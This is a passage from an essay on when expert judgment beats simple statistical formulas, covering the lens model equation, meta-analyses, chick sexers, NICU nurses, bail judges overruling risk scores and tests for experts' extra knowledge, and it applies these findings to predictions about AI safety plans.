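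Nobody knows the best weights in advance, and estimating them from a small sample can easily lose more than 0.03. Dawes says it can take as many as 15 or 20 cases per cue before fitted weights do better than unit weights on new cases. The table fits this advice fairly well, since unit weights won in the Illinois data, with nine students per cue, and fitted weights won easily in Goldberg's, with 78 patients per cue. Investors face the same problem when they try to calculate the ideal share of their money to put into each asset. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, cites a 2009 study by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, who estimated that an investor with 50 assets would need about 500 years of data before the calculated shares reliably beat equal ones.

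Adding cues also makes their errors cancel. If three unrelated cues each correlate 0.30 with the outcome, their sum correlates 0.90/√3, or 0.52. The gain shrinks when the cues overlap. If each pair of cues correlates 0.5, the sum correlates only 0.37 with the outcome. The same cancelling explains why unit weights must beat the average random formula. The average of thousands of random formulas is in effect a formula with unit weights, and the average of many imperfect predictors correlates more highly with the outcome than the predictors do on average.

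The remaining objection is that an expert doesn't add up cues at all, since she may see that one fact changes the meaning of another. Dawes's 1972 paper gives reasons why a weighted sum still comes close. In the problems that psychologists studied, each cue tended to point the same way whatever the others were. For example, more signs of paranoia made psychosis more likely in any patient. Under that condition, a sum approximates many complicated rules. In the ellipse experiment, the experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying the cues in pairs and adding the products, but a plain sum of the cues had a correlation of 0.97 with that value, so using the true rule could raise the correlation by only 0.03.

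Measurement error also favors simple sums. Suppose students succeed only if two abilities both exceed some threshold. With perfect tests, the best rule is a cutoff on each test, and a high score on one can't make up for a failure on the other. But real tests are inexact, so a student who scores just above the cutoff on one test may have an ability below the threshold. She needs a higher score on the other test to be as likely to succeed as a student who is comfortably above both cutoffs. A higher score on one test can now compensate for a lower score on the other, and the more error the tests contain, the closer the best rule comes to a weighted sum.

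These arguments have two limits that matter for AI. First, someone must know whether each cue raises or lowers the prediction. Reversing one of two equally good, unrelated cues removes all of the formula's accuracy, because X − Y has a correlation of zero with X + Y. People who argue about AI often disagree about a cue's direction. For example, a company that reports many safety failures may be careless or unusually candid. Second, weights matter more when cues are negatively correlated. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the two lopsided scores have a correlation of only 0.50.

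The choice of cues matters as well. In Goldberg's data, unit weights reached 0.34, but the rule that adds three of the scales and subtracts two others reached 0.44, close to the 0.46 of the best possible weights. That rule also gives its cues equal weight, but it leaves out six of the scales. Harford discusses a formula that predicts whether couples are happy by subtracting how often they fight from how often they have sex, and says some expertise is "smuggled into the choice of variables". An equally simple formula based on an irrelevant variable, such as rainfall in Nigeria, would be useless.

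Unit weights can be used even when nobody has recorded any outcomes. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what mattered in a bullet, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those counts. The policymakers named stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders, but they couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that the experts rated better on every count than the one in use, and the city adopted it. The case shows that equal weights can settle an argument, but it doesn't test their accuracy, because the only evidence that the bullet was better came from the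 experts' ratings.

### The lens model equation

Dawes's table shows that judges lose to crude formulas, but it doesn't show how much they lose through inconsistency and how much through bad weighting, or whether they know anything that the formulas miss. An equation from the 1960s separates these. It grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model", which treats the cues as a lens between a person and the thing she is judging. A researcher fits two weighted sums to the same cues. One comes as close as possible to the outcomes, and the other, the model of the judge, comes as close as possible to the judgments. The judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between her judgments and the outcomes, is then

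accuracy = G × Rs × Re + C × √(1 − Rs²) × √(1 − Re²)

- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum fitted to them. It measures how predictable the criterion is from these cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the judgments and the model of the judge. It measures consistency, or how closely her answers follow a stable rule.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high when she weighs the cues much as she should.
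- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if, when she rates a case higher than her usual policy would, the outcome also tends to be higher than the cues would suggest.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of judgments and outcomes, however the judge thinks. The first half is the accuracy that weighted sums can account for. The second half is everything else she gets right, and C, her residual knowledge, is the closest this research comes to measuring skill that she can't put into words. Rs is a slightly flawed measure of consistency, because it is also lower for a judge who consistently follows a rule that isn't a weighted sum. Goldberg thought this mattered little in practice because, by his account, ten years of research had shown that weighted sums often predict a judge's answers about as well as the judge's own repeated answers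 do.

Suppose an expert weighs the cues well (G = 0.9), is fairly consistent (Rs = 0.8), works on a fairly predictable problem (Re = 0.8) and has a little residual knowledge (C = 0.1). The first term of the equation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 and the second is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so her accuracy is 0.612. The model of the judge, a formula that copies how she weighs the cues, is perfectly consistent and has no residual knowledge, so its accuracy is G × Re = 0.72. Her inconsistency lowers her accuracy by 0.144, and her residual knowledge makes up a quarter of that. She would need C = 0.4 to match the formula.

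Rearranging the equation gives the level of residual knowledge at which any judge equals her own model:

break-even C = G × Re/√(1 − Re²) × √((1 − Rs)/(1 + Rs))

An expert with Rs = 0.95 and the other values unchanged would need a C of only 0.19. The required C also falls when the cues predict the outcome poorly. With Re = 0.3 and Rs back at 0.8, it is about 0.09. So if the facts that anyone can list are poor predictors of which safety plans will fail, an AI researcher needs only slight residual knowledge to do better than a formula made from her own ratings. This is only mildly encouraging, because both would then predict poorly. With C = 0.1, her accuracy and the formula's would both be 0.27.

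C also determines how much an expert can add to the best formula, as opposed to the formula that copies her. If a researcher includes the expert's judgment as an extra cue and gives it the ideal weight, the square of the formula's correlation with the outcome rises from Re² to Re² + (1 − Re²) × C². When Re is 0.8, a C of 0.1 raises the correlation from 0.800 to 0.802, and a C of 0.4 raises it to 0.835. An expert with a small C therefore knows something that the formula misses, but it would take a very large sample of ordinary cases to notice the difference.

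### The measured values

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these numbers for 259 judgment tasks involving almost 320,000 judgments in total. Their final version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks. The averages below come from the 2007 version.

| | Tasks | Accuracy | G | Re | Rs | C | Accuracy of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
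| All judges | 259 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Some training | 29 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

Across all the tasks, people weighed the cues fairly well, and most of their shortfall came from inconsistency. The average C is low partly because many laboratory studies didn't report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered it as zero. They thought this was reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data, but it means that those studies provide no evidence about unstated skill.

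The experts' row, the most interesting one for anyone who claims such skill, has the highest C and almost no advantage for the models. Putting the experts' averages into the equation gives roughly 0.42 for the first half and 0.06 for the second. Perfect consistency would have raised the first half to 0.50, so the experts' residual knowledge was real and nearly made up for the roughly 0.08 they lost to inconsistency. They were no more accurate than the novices, but the two groups mostly worked on different problems, and the experts' problems were somewhat less predictable.

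Part of that residual knowledge may come from extra information rather than better judgment. C averaged 0.13 in tasks where people had to find or estimate the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 in tasks where the experimenter supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth suspected that people in the first kind of task were using facts the researchers had left out of their formulas. An expert can therefore have a high C because she noticed facts the formula lacks, even if she combines facts no better than a formula would.

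Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, examined a smaller set of 35 studies, covering 52 tasks. They left out every study in which people could learn from feedback, since people rarely get any in ordinary working life. The models of the judges were more accurate than the judges by 0.07 on average. Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 tasks in which the model did better, but their task-by-task figures, rounded to two decimal places, show 35 wins for the model, 6 ties and 11 wins for the judge.

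Several of the judges who beat their models were professionals. Managers at life insurance agencies won by 0.08 when they predicted which salesmen would succeed. Polygraph examiners deciding who had stolen something won by 0.06, and general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant won by 0.05, though their decisions were scored against another expert's guideline. The professionals' largest margins, 0.14 and 0.17, came from clinicians who estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests. But five students who did the same task beat their models by 0.19, so experience doesn't explain the clinicians' success. The task also had only 30 cases for ten cues, too few to fit a formula with any confidence. In all of these tasks, the judges beat only a formula that imitated their own judgments. Libby's loan officers did that too, but still lost to a single well-chosen ratio.

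It is unclear whether expertise protects a judge from losing to her model. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's simpler analysis, the models gained 0.03 over experts and 0.12 over novices, which agrees with Karelaia and Hogarth. The confidence interval for the gain over experts runs from −0.07 to 0.10, so that gain could be zero. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error, using 44 of the tasks, the gains became 0.22 over experts and 0.17 over novices, which reverses the order. They found no clear evidence either way. Two of the studies gave experts and novices the same problems. In the inkblot study, both groups beat their models. In the other, two experts and two students forecast the weather, and the models gained nothing over them.

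In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) adjust G upward because random error in a judge's ratings or in the recorded outcomes makes the measured G lower than the true one. The corrected figures need careful reading because they estimate how well a model would do with perfect measurement, which nobody making a real decision has. The researchers also left out C because it had averaged only 0.08 in earlier research. That is sensible for studying how people weigh cues, but C is the one number that might reflect unstated skill.

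### What a small C can miss

A C near zero counts against an expert's claim to see a pattern in the listed facts that no simple formula could capture. On the cases studied, her departures from her own usual policy did almost nothing to improve her predictions. She may still have something to offer beyond the formula, because C depends heavily on what the researchers showed her.

Most of the judges in Kaufmann and Wittmann's studies worked from written summaries. A doctor who is good at noticing how a patient breathes can't use that skill when she has only a sheet of test results, so a study of such sheets will give her a low C. Experts may also have used their skill earlier, when they turned what they saw into cues. The pathologists whom the psychologist Hillel Einhorn studied are the best-known example. Such skill would appear in Re, as the quality of the cues, and the formula would get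 the credit for it.

Rare cases hardly affect C either. The average judge in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection made 88 judgments per task, and in a quarter of the tasks the average was 25 or fewer. If an expert has special knowledge of a kind of case that comes up once in 500, most of these studies would not have included one. Even in a larger study, judging one such case correctly would barely change a correlation across hundreds of routine cases. An AI researcher who claims to recognise a rare and disastrous kind of failure is claiming this kind of special knowledge.

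Chance lowers C too. The variation that the formulas leave unexplained includes a good deal of luck in the outcomes and some inconsistency in the expert's judgments. If chance made up three quarters of the unexplained variation in each, and the remaining quarters had a correlation of 0.40, the measured C would be only 0.10. In Goldberg's data, the typical judge had a C of 0.08, but the average of all 29 judges had a C of 0.13, because averaging removed much of the noise and kept what the judges shared. The group therefore had more knowledge beyond the formulas than the typical judge's C showed.

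How much this noise excuses the expert depends on the question. A psychologist who wants to know whether unstated skill exists should allow for the noise. A regulator who has one researcher's opinion about one safety plan can't, because that opinion includes the noise. Asking several researchers independently and averaging their answers would remove some of it, if they don't all make the same mistake.

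A large C would also be inconclusive evidence for the expert. It would show that her judgments contain something useful that the weighted sums lack, but that could be an unrecorded fact or a nonlinear relation between one cue and the outcome. The loan officers' apparent advantage over their models disappeared when Goldberg changed the scale of the ratios, so a formula could express whatever they knew about those ratios.

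## Skill in noticing, as distinct from skill in weighing

In a study Hillel Einhorn published in 1972, three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system that was incurable when they were diagnosed. For each slide, the pathologists rated nine features they thought relevant to the severity of the disease, then rated its overall severity. All the patients had died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how many months each had lived.

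Dawes reports that the correlations between the pathologists' overall ratings and survival were all virtually zero. Some even had the wrong sign, meaning that patients whose disease was rated as worse lived slightly longer. But when Einhorn built a formula from the pathologists' ratings of the nine features, its predictions had what Dawes and colleagues call a "modest but significant" relation to survival. The pathologists had noticed and recorded things in the slides that bore on how long a patient would live, but their overall ratings didn't reflect them.

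The problem must have been the pathologists' weights, rather than inconsistency, the usual problem in Goldberg's work. If they had weighed the features well but inconsistently, models of their judgments would have predicted better than the pathologists themselves. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the difference at −0.01, so applying the same weights consistently would not have helped. It is unusual for weights to matter this much, because most sets of weights give similar answers when every cue has the right direction. Either some features pointed the opposite way from what the pathologists believed, or the informative ones counted for little in their overall ratings.

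In the pathologists' defence, they were rating how severe the disease looked, and survival depends on much that isn't on a slide. Colby, Hoppe and Warnke (1982), in *Hodgkin's Disease*, analysed 659 patients treated at Stanford and found that age, stage and treatment mattered more for relapse-free survival than the appearance of the tissue. Only a few tissue features, such as the number of lymphocytes, still made a difference. Nobody could have predicted survival very well from slides alone, which explains why Einhorn's formula had only modest success. But because the formula was also limited to the slides, this doesn't explain why the overall ratings failed.

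Noticing is fallible as well. Holman, Matz and colleagues (1983), in *Inter-observer variation in the histopathological reporting of Hodgkin's disease*, measured how far nine pathologists agreed about the features they use to classify the disease. The pathologists agreed more easily on whether a slide contained nodules or a distinctive type of large cell than on other features. A pathologist's reliability as an observer can therefore depend on the feature.

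Dawes concluded from Einhorn's study that experts in general are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it. He compared them to chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than lesser experts do but know which moves to look at. A formula can't replace people in deciding what to look for, and Dawes thought their special expertise lay in making that decision.

Some pathologists have divided the work this way. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (1992) describes a computer program, begun in 1983, for diagnosing lymph node diseases. More than 60 diseases can invade a lymph node, and a pathologist can easily recognise over 100 features under the microscope. The pathologist reports the features, and the program works out which diseases they suggest.

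### Impressions as inputs

Anyone with the right training can see the features on a biopsy slide. The 1941 study of electroshock therapy is a harder test, because many of its 30 cues were judgments. According to Grove and Meehl, the cues ranged from how long the psychosis had lasted to whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character, and none was a test score. The weights came from someone's reading of earlier studies. The resulting scale still beat the staff's predictions in all five categories of outcome. It correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatrists identified 52%. Among those who didn't improve at all, the scale identified 85% and the psychiatrists 49%.

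The duration of the psychosis and a few other fairly objective facts may account for most of the ratings' predictive value, and the Freudian character types may have added little. But a simple sum still made better use of the ratings than the psychiatrists did.

The psychologists Drew Westen and Joel Weinberger made the fullest case for the expert as observer in *When Clinical Description Becomes Statistical Prediction* (2004). They argued that psychologists had used the word "clinical" for both the person who makes the observations and the informal way of combining them. They accepted that formulas usually combine observations better, but said that fifty years of such results had little bearing on whether clinicians observe accurately, because few of the studies had tested this. They proposed that clinicians record what they see on a standard instrument. Westen had helped to develop one,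 in which a clinician sorts 200 statements about personality by how well each describes the patient, giving each statement a numerical score.

Westen and Weinberger cited research in which descriptions of this kind agreed with facts about patients' lives, such as stays in psychiatric hospitals. This is encouraging, but a clinician who knows that a patient has been in hospital twice may describe him differently because of it, in which case the description partly restates the fact it is supposed to predict. A better test is to have someone forecast later events without knowing what happened.

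Their argument changes how we should interpret some of the earlier defeats. In Sarbin's study of college grades, nobody put the counsellors' impressions from the interviews into the equation, so we can't tell from the study whether the counsellors noticed nothing useful or noticed something and weighed it badly. The Pennsylvania parole study is more informative because the interviewers recorded some of their impressions as ratings. Dawes and colleagues report that, among men later convicted of new crimes, the interviewers' ratings of how assaultive each man was had a correlation of 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, so the interviewers had noticed something relevant. However, past heroin use, recorded as yes or no, had a correlation of 0.45, and anyone could have found that in the file.

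The advantage of seeing the patient can also be temporary. Dawes and colleagues mention a 1989 study in which a doctor who had examined intensive care patients made better predictions than the APACHE-II scoring system. By 1991 other researchers had shown that the next version was better than such judgments at predicting whether patients would survive to leave hospital.

Dawes and colleagues admit that noticing is hard to separate from weighing. Suppose a pathologist reports that a slide has a nasty look overall. This might be a cue to enter in the formula with the other nine, or it might already be the pathologist's own verdict. Nearly every cue involves some human interpretation, and nobody has a rule for where coding cues stops and combining them starts. In practice, a researcher with enough cases can avoid the question by entering the nasty look as a tenth cue and testing whether the formula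 predicts better with it.

Like the pathologists, an AI researcher who is certain that a safety plan will fail may notice things in the plan that outsiders miss, yet her certainty may have no predictive value. A funder would do well to ask her what she sees as well as what she concludes. But Einhorn could tell which of the pathologists' judgments were useful only because he had 193 survival times. Without them, the overall ratings would have looked like the most expert part of the pathologists' work.

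### Getting experts to say more

If an expert's skill lies in noticing, others can use it only if she can report what she notices. People who sex day-old chicks for a living are the stock example of experts who can't. Horsey (2002) writes in *The art of chicken sexing* that in many cases they claim to have no idea how they decide. They look at a chick's rear end and see whether it is male or female.

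Egg producers want to get rid of male chicks before spending money on feed, and a professional chick sexer can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. The sexer squeezes the chick to expose a bump about the size of a pinhead and looks at it for about half a second. The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to work out how the male and female bumps differ from a published set of pictures, without success.

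In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar describe visiting Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asking him to circle the critical area in each picture of a chick. Once they knew where to look, they saw that a bump there was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They sketched the contrast, and Carlson agreed that it was right.

They then tested whether the contrast was enough to teach a beginner. Thirty-six students and academics with no experience judged the sex of the chicks in 18 pictures, nine of which showed males. One group then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where the bump is and what shape to look for, and judged the same pictures again in a different order. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, also judged the pictures. The second column below adjusts the scores for how common each type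 of chick is, because the pictures had originally been chosen to show rare and difficult types.

| | Correct on the 18 pictures | Adjusted for how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The novices who took the test twice without the sheet did slightly worse the second time, falling from 59% to 54%, so practice doesn't explain the improvement. The instructed novices also began to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals. Across the pictures, the correlation between their accuracy and the professionals' rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 after, which suggests that the sheet captured much of what the professionals were doing.

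The test does not show that a minute's reading is worth 24 years of work. The professionals were used to live chicks, which they can squeeze to change the shape of the bump, and several disliked having to judge from photographs. All five got one female wrong because the angle of the picture made a concave bump look convex. Biederman and Shiffrar had also worked out their rule from the same 18 pictures they used in the test, so the novices' 84% may be inflated, as a formula's score can be when it hasn't been tried on new cases. The sheet taught only the visual part of the job, which also takes nimble hands. *Facial Chick Sexing*, a 2024 paper on a different technique, still lists long training as a drawback of the traditional method.

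In interviews, the professionals estimated that they needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and years more to learn the rare types in which the usual contrast is hard to see. None remembered being shown a simple diagram. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results, which partly explains why they hadn't spelled out the rule. They had a name for the bump (the "bead"), and some described males as round and females as pointy, which is most of the rule. But it took a psychologist who knew which kinds of shape people can easily tell apart to see that this was the important part.

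Polanyi's witnesses needed similar help to describe a face, and got it from a collection of pictures of noses. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993), in *Critical Decision Method*, helped nurses who look after premature babies in intensive care by interviewing them. Experienced nurses could sometimes tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. The interviewers asked them to go back over particular babies and say what they had seen at each point. The nurses described a range of warning signs, including some that nobody had yet published in nursing or medicine. In a few cases, what pointed to infection in a baby was the reverse of what points to it in an adult.

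A list of signs that nurses remember isn't yet evidence that the signs predict infection. According to the grant database Grantome, the project's plan was for experienced and novice nurses to evaluate a profile based on the interviews. Their approval would show that the profile seemed accurate to nurses, which is a weaker test than counting how many babies with each sign turned out to be infected.

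*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the same kind of interview to study necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that killed 20% to 40% of the babies who developed it. Militello interviewed 14 nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts and five nurses with one to three years in intensive care, for up to two hours each. Each nurse described a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease and then, if she could, one in which she had suspected it wrongly and one that she had missed. Asking about errors was a sensible precaution because people like to talk about the times their hunches were right.

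The textbooks Militello consulted often listed the signs of the disease without separating early ones from late ones. The nurses did separate them, and she could write down roughly how they reasoned:

- One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly, make an experienced nurse start looking for more.
- Two or more of these together with signs of infection, such as a change of colour, usually make her tell a doctor or the nurse in charge.
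- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, means that the baby needs attention immediately.

Militello's framework of signs of infection is close to being a formula. A hospital could print it on a card and compare its warnings with the nurses'. Yet one of the signs is "look of the baby". The interviews recovered much of what the nurses knew, but this sign only names something that a nurse still has to see for herself.

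Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experts and the less experienced nurses, and suggested that two years might be enough to learn the strategies. The experts may also have some further skill that the interviews didn't reach, or they may have no further skill. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to score both groups' judgments of the same babies, including the many who show an early sign and turn out to be fine. The interviews are still useful without that test. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes how researchers drew on such interviews to write realistic scenarios for teaching nursing students to recognise sepsis.

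### Predictors that have a score but no stated rule

Experts may never write down some of what they know. That matters less than it seems to, because other people can check a prediction without an explanation from whoever made it. The clearest recent example is MAI-DxO, Microsoft AI's diagnostic system. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) described a study, published that month in *Science*, that compared the system with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, and then gave a diagnosis.

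| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The system was right more than twice as often as the physicians on the very hard cases, even though the physicians could consult reference materials for them. Its lead on the more typical cases matters more for everyday medicine, since few patients have an illness unusual enough for a journal to publish.

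Nobody can write down the rule MAI-DxO uses to get from symptoms to a diagnosis. It relies on language models, which contain billions of numbers that no one can read as a list of cues and weights. These models can produce reasons for an answer, but those reasons may not be what led to it. So although MAI-DxO is a machine, in this respect it is more like a physician with a hunch than like Burgess's 21 points.

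The system chose its own questions and tests as well as interpreting the results, so the comparison doesn't show whether it is better at noticing or at weighing. The cases were also simulations, so physicians who are good at spotting that a patient looks ill couldn't use that skill, and nobody could ask a specialist to look at a rash. These are reasons to want trials in real clinics, but they are unrelated to the system's inability to state its rule.

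Hatcheries took the same attitude to the chick sexers. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers a cent for each bird they got right, charged them 35 cents for each mistake, and had no need to ask how they did it. The comparisons with formulas since 1954 are a reason to distrust expert judgment that nobody has scored, and many of the experts whom the formulas outperformed could have given good reasons for their predictions. The worried AI researcher has no such score for her predictions about safety plans. Saying more about what she sees wouldn't supply one, but it would give other people something to look for in the plan.

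## Exceptions that the formula does not know about

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for sometimes trusting an expert over a formula. Suppose records show that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A psychologist who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict that he stays home this Friday, and she will almost certainly be right. Psychologists use the term "broken-leg exception" for a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out. The worried AI researcher could defend herself in the same way. She could accept that formulas may do better on ordinary cases, but argue that she knows a fact of this kind about this safety plan.

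In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), Meehl explained how a good formula can lack such an obvious fact. Broken legs are so rare that a researcher could study several hundred people without seeing one, so the data can't show how much weight to give it. The researcher doesn't need data for this, because everyone knows that a broken leg makes it hard to get about. Meehl wrote that people mostly have to use their heads because no formula exists. When a formula does exist and its prediction differs from theirs, they should overrule it if the case is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

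Meehl added a condition at the end of his 1954 book, in a passage that Recht quotes. An expert who says that a case is different is making a prediction, and we can count how often such predictions come true. If the actuarial table still does better on those cases, Meehl wrote, we would be "well advised to ignore" the expert.

Recht thinks that scoring experts by their average success all but guarantees that the formula will do better. Take 100 people with identical records, 80 of whom keep their parole. A method that uses only the record has to make the same prediction for all 100, and the best it can do is predict that they will all keep their parole, which is right 80 times. An expert who sees only the record can't expect to do better. To beat the formula, she needs a fact missing from the record that separates some of the 20 from the 80.

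### The arithmetic of overruling a formula

Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 out of 100 right. An expert reviews them and reverses 20. Each reversal either corrects an error or creates one, so the number of correct predictions rises only if more than 10 of those 20 were wrong.

| Formula errors among the 20 reversals | Correct predictions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 68 |
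| 6 | 72 |
| 10 | 80 |
| 12 | 84 |

If the expert picked 20 cases to reverse at random, about four would be errors, because a fifth of the formula's predictions are wrong. If she finds six, she is doing better than chance and knows something about when the formula fails, but she still lowers its accuracy from 80 to 72 correct predictions out of 100. To avoid lowering the formula's accuracy, she has to be right in at least half of her reversals. This gets harder as the formula gets better. With a formula that is right 95% of the time, she would have to find errors at ten times the rate of chance.

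The expert who found six errors might still have improved accuracy by reversing fewer predictions. If she had reversed only the five she doubted most, and four of those were errors, accuracy would have risen to 83.

The example of Professor Glotz's Fridays shows how strong a fact must be to justify reversing the formula's prediction. The odds are nine to one that he goes to the cinema. A fact makes staying at home the better prediction only if it is more than nine times as likely on Fridays when he stays in as on Fridays when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets that threshold. Suppose instead that he looked tired at lunch, which is twice as likely on Fridays when he stays in. The chance that he goes then falls from 90% to 82%. The psychologist is right to consider his tiredness, but she should still predict that he goes.

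These calculations treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. With AI, missing a disaster could do far more harm than a false alarm, but a formula can account for this with a lower probability threshold for warnings. High stakes are a reason for more warnings from both the expert and the formula, but they don't make the expert better at choosing when to override the formula.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

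In Grove's review, the experts had extra data in seven of the eight studies where they beat the formula, although extra data didn't help them overall. A more direct way to test their exceptions is to check how accurate experts are when they see the formula's answer and overrule it.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) ran such a test on bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. A points system scores each risk from 1 to 6 and recommends detention for anyone with the highest score for a new arrest. The judge reads the scores in a report that also contains facts the system ignores, such as a detailed description of the charges or a note that the defendant may be mentally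 ill. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges handled 37,855 cases and overruled the recommendation in 18% of them, an average of about 110 times per judge.

These decisions are hard to score because a defendant in jail can't miss court, so nobody learns whether a judge was right to detain someone the formula would have released. A lenient judge will also see more misconduct than a strict one, because she releases riskier people. Angelova and colleagues accounted for leniency by comparing each judge with what the formula would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. They estimated what the detained defendants would have done by using the court's rota, which in effect assigns judges at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. The most lenient judges released many defendants of the kind that stricter judges detained, and those defendants' cases show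 how such people behave.

On average, the judges' departures from the formula raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the formula when they overruled it, while the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random whom to overrule.

Those six or so judges would have been hard to pick out in advance. They had similar politics to the other judges and about as much experience. They also overruled the formula about as often, and for defendants who were similar on the recorded facts. The one notable difference in background was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

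The better judges differed from the others in how they used facts outside the score. Angelova and colleagues built formulas that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, much as Goldberg had built models of his psychologists. The better judges did better than the formulas that imitated them, while the others did worse. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others said they gave far more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people in other cases but became no more accurate.

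The exact percentages depend on how the researchers estimated what detained defendants would have done if released. Without the comparison between lenient and strict judges, the share of judges who did worse than the formula could be anything from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues got similar results from several versions of the comparison, which is reassuring. The judges also worked largely on paper. They usually decided before the hearing, which was held by video and generally lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to notice anything about the defendant in person.

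Angelova and colleagues mention a similar result from hiring, where managers who often overrode the recommendations hired worse employees. The bail study is more encouraging for experts because it shows that a few people can improve on a formula, but finding them required counting outcomes, as Meehl said it would.

### Testing for knowledge that the formula lacks

An expert who overrules a formula too often may know something useful and still make the predictions worse. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to detect such knowledge. In its example, an outcome depends on two facts. The formula includes only the first, but uses its exact value. The expert sees both but registers only whether each is high or low, and she is inconsistent. She may well be less accurate than the formula, even though only she has information about the second fact.

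They tried their test on the records of 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the gut. Emergency doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard risk score for these patients uses nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure, two blood tests and whether the patient has fainted. Alur and colleagues treated a decision to admit as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, would die within 30 days, or would be back in hospital within 30 days of being sent home. The test has four steps:

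1. Pair up patients who have the same values for all nine facts. Any algorithm that uses only these facts, however sophisticated, has to treat the two patients alike.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the doctors' decisions, so that each patient gets the other's.
3. Count the errors in the resulting set of decisions, then repeat the coin tosses until there are 1,000 such sets.
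4. Compare these with the errors in the real decisions. If the doctors used nothing of value beyond the nine facts, swapping should make no systematic difference. If the real decisions have fewer errors than almost all the shuffled sets, the doctors must have known something else.

A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. Among 1,000 pairs of identical patients, 44 were like this. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

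The same doctors were less accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting every patient with a score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time and would have included 98% of the patients who had a bad outcome. The doctors admitted 99% of those patients. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore not have revealed what the doctors knew.

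The test can't identify the extra knowledge. Alur and colleagues mention that a doctor might, for example, learn by asking that a patient takes blood thinners. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them and the patient's records may not either.

The doctors' decisions may also have affected the outcomes. A patient at home can't have an urgent procedure in hospital, so a decision to send him home may look correct only because nobody treated him. The researchers reduced this problem by counting patients who came back, and a different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed the procedure. But some of the doctors' apparent skill could still be due to the effect of their own decisions.

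The doctors' extra information may improve forecasts only slightly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, returned to the same patients and sorted them into seven groups within which a simple decision tree could hardly tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The doctors' decisions still helped to distinguish them. But when the researchers used those decisions to improve forecasts for 724 patients held back for testing, the average squared error fell only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

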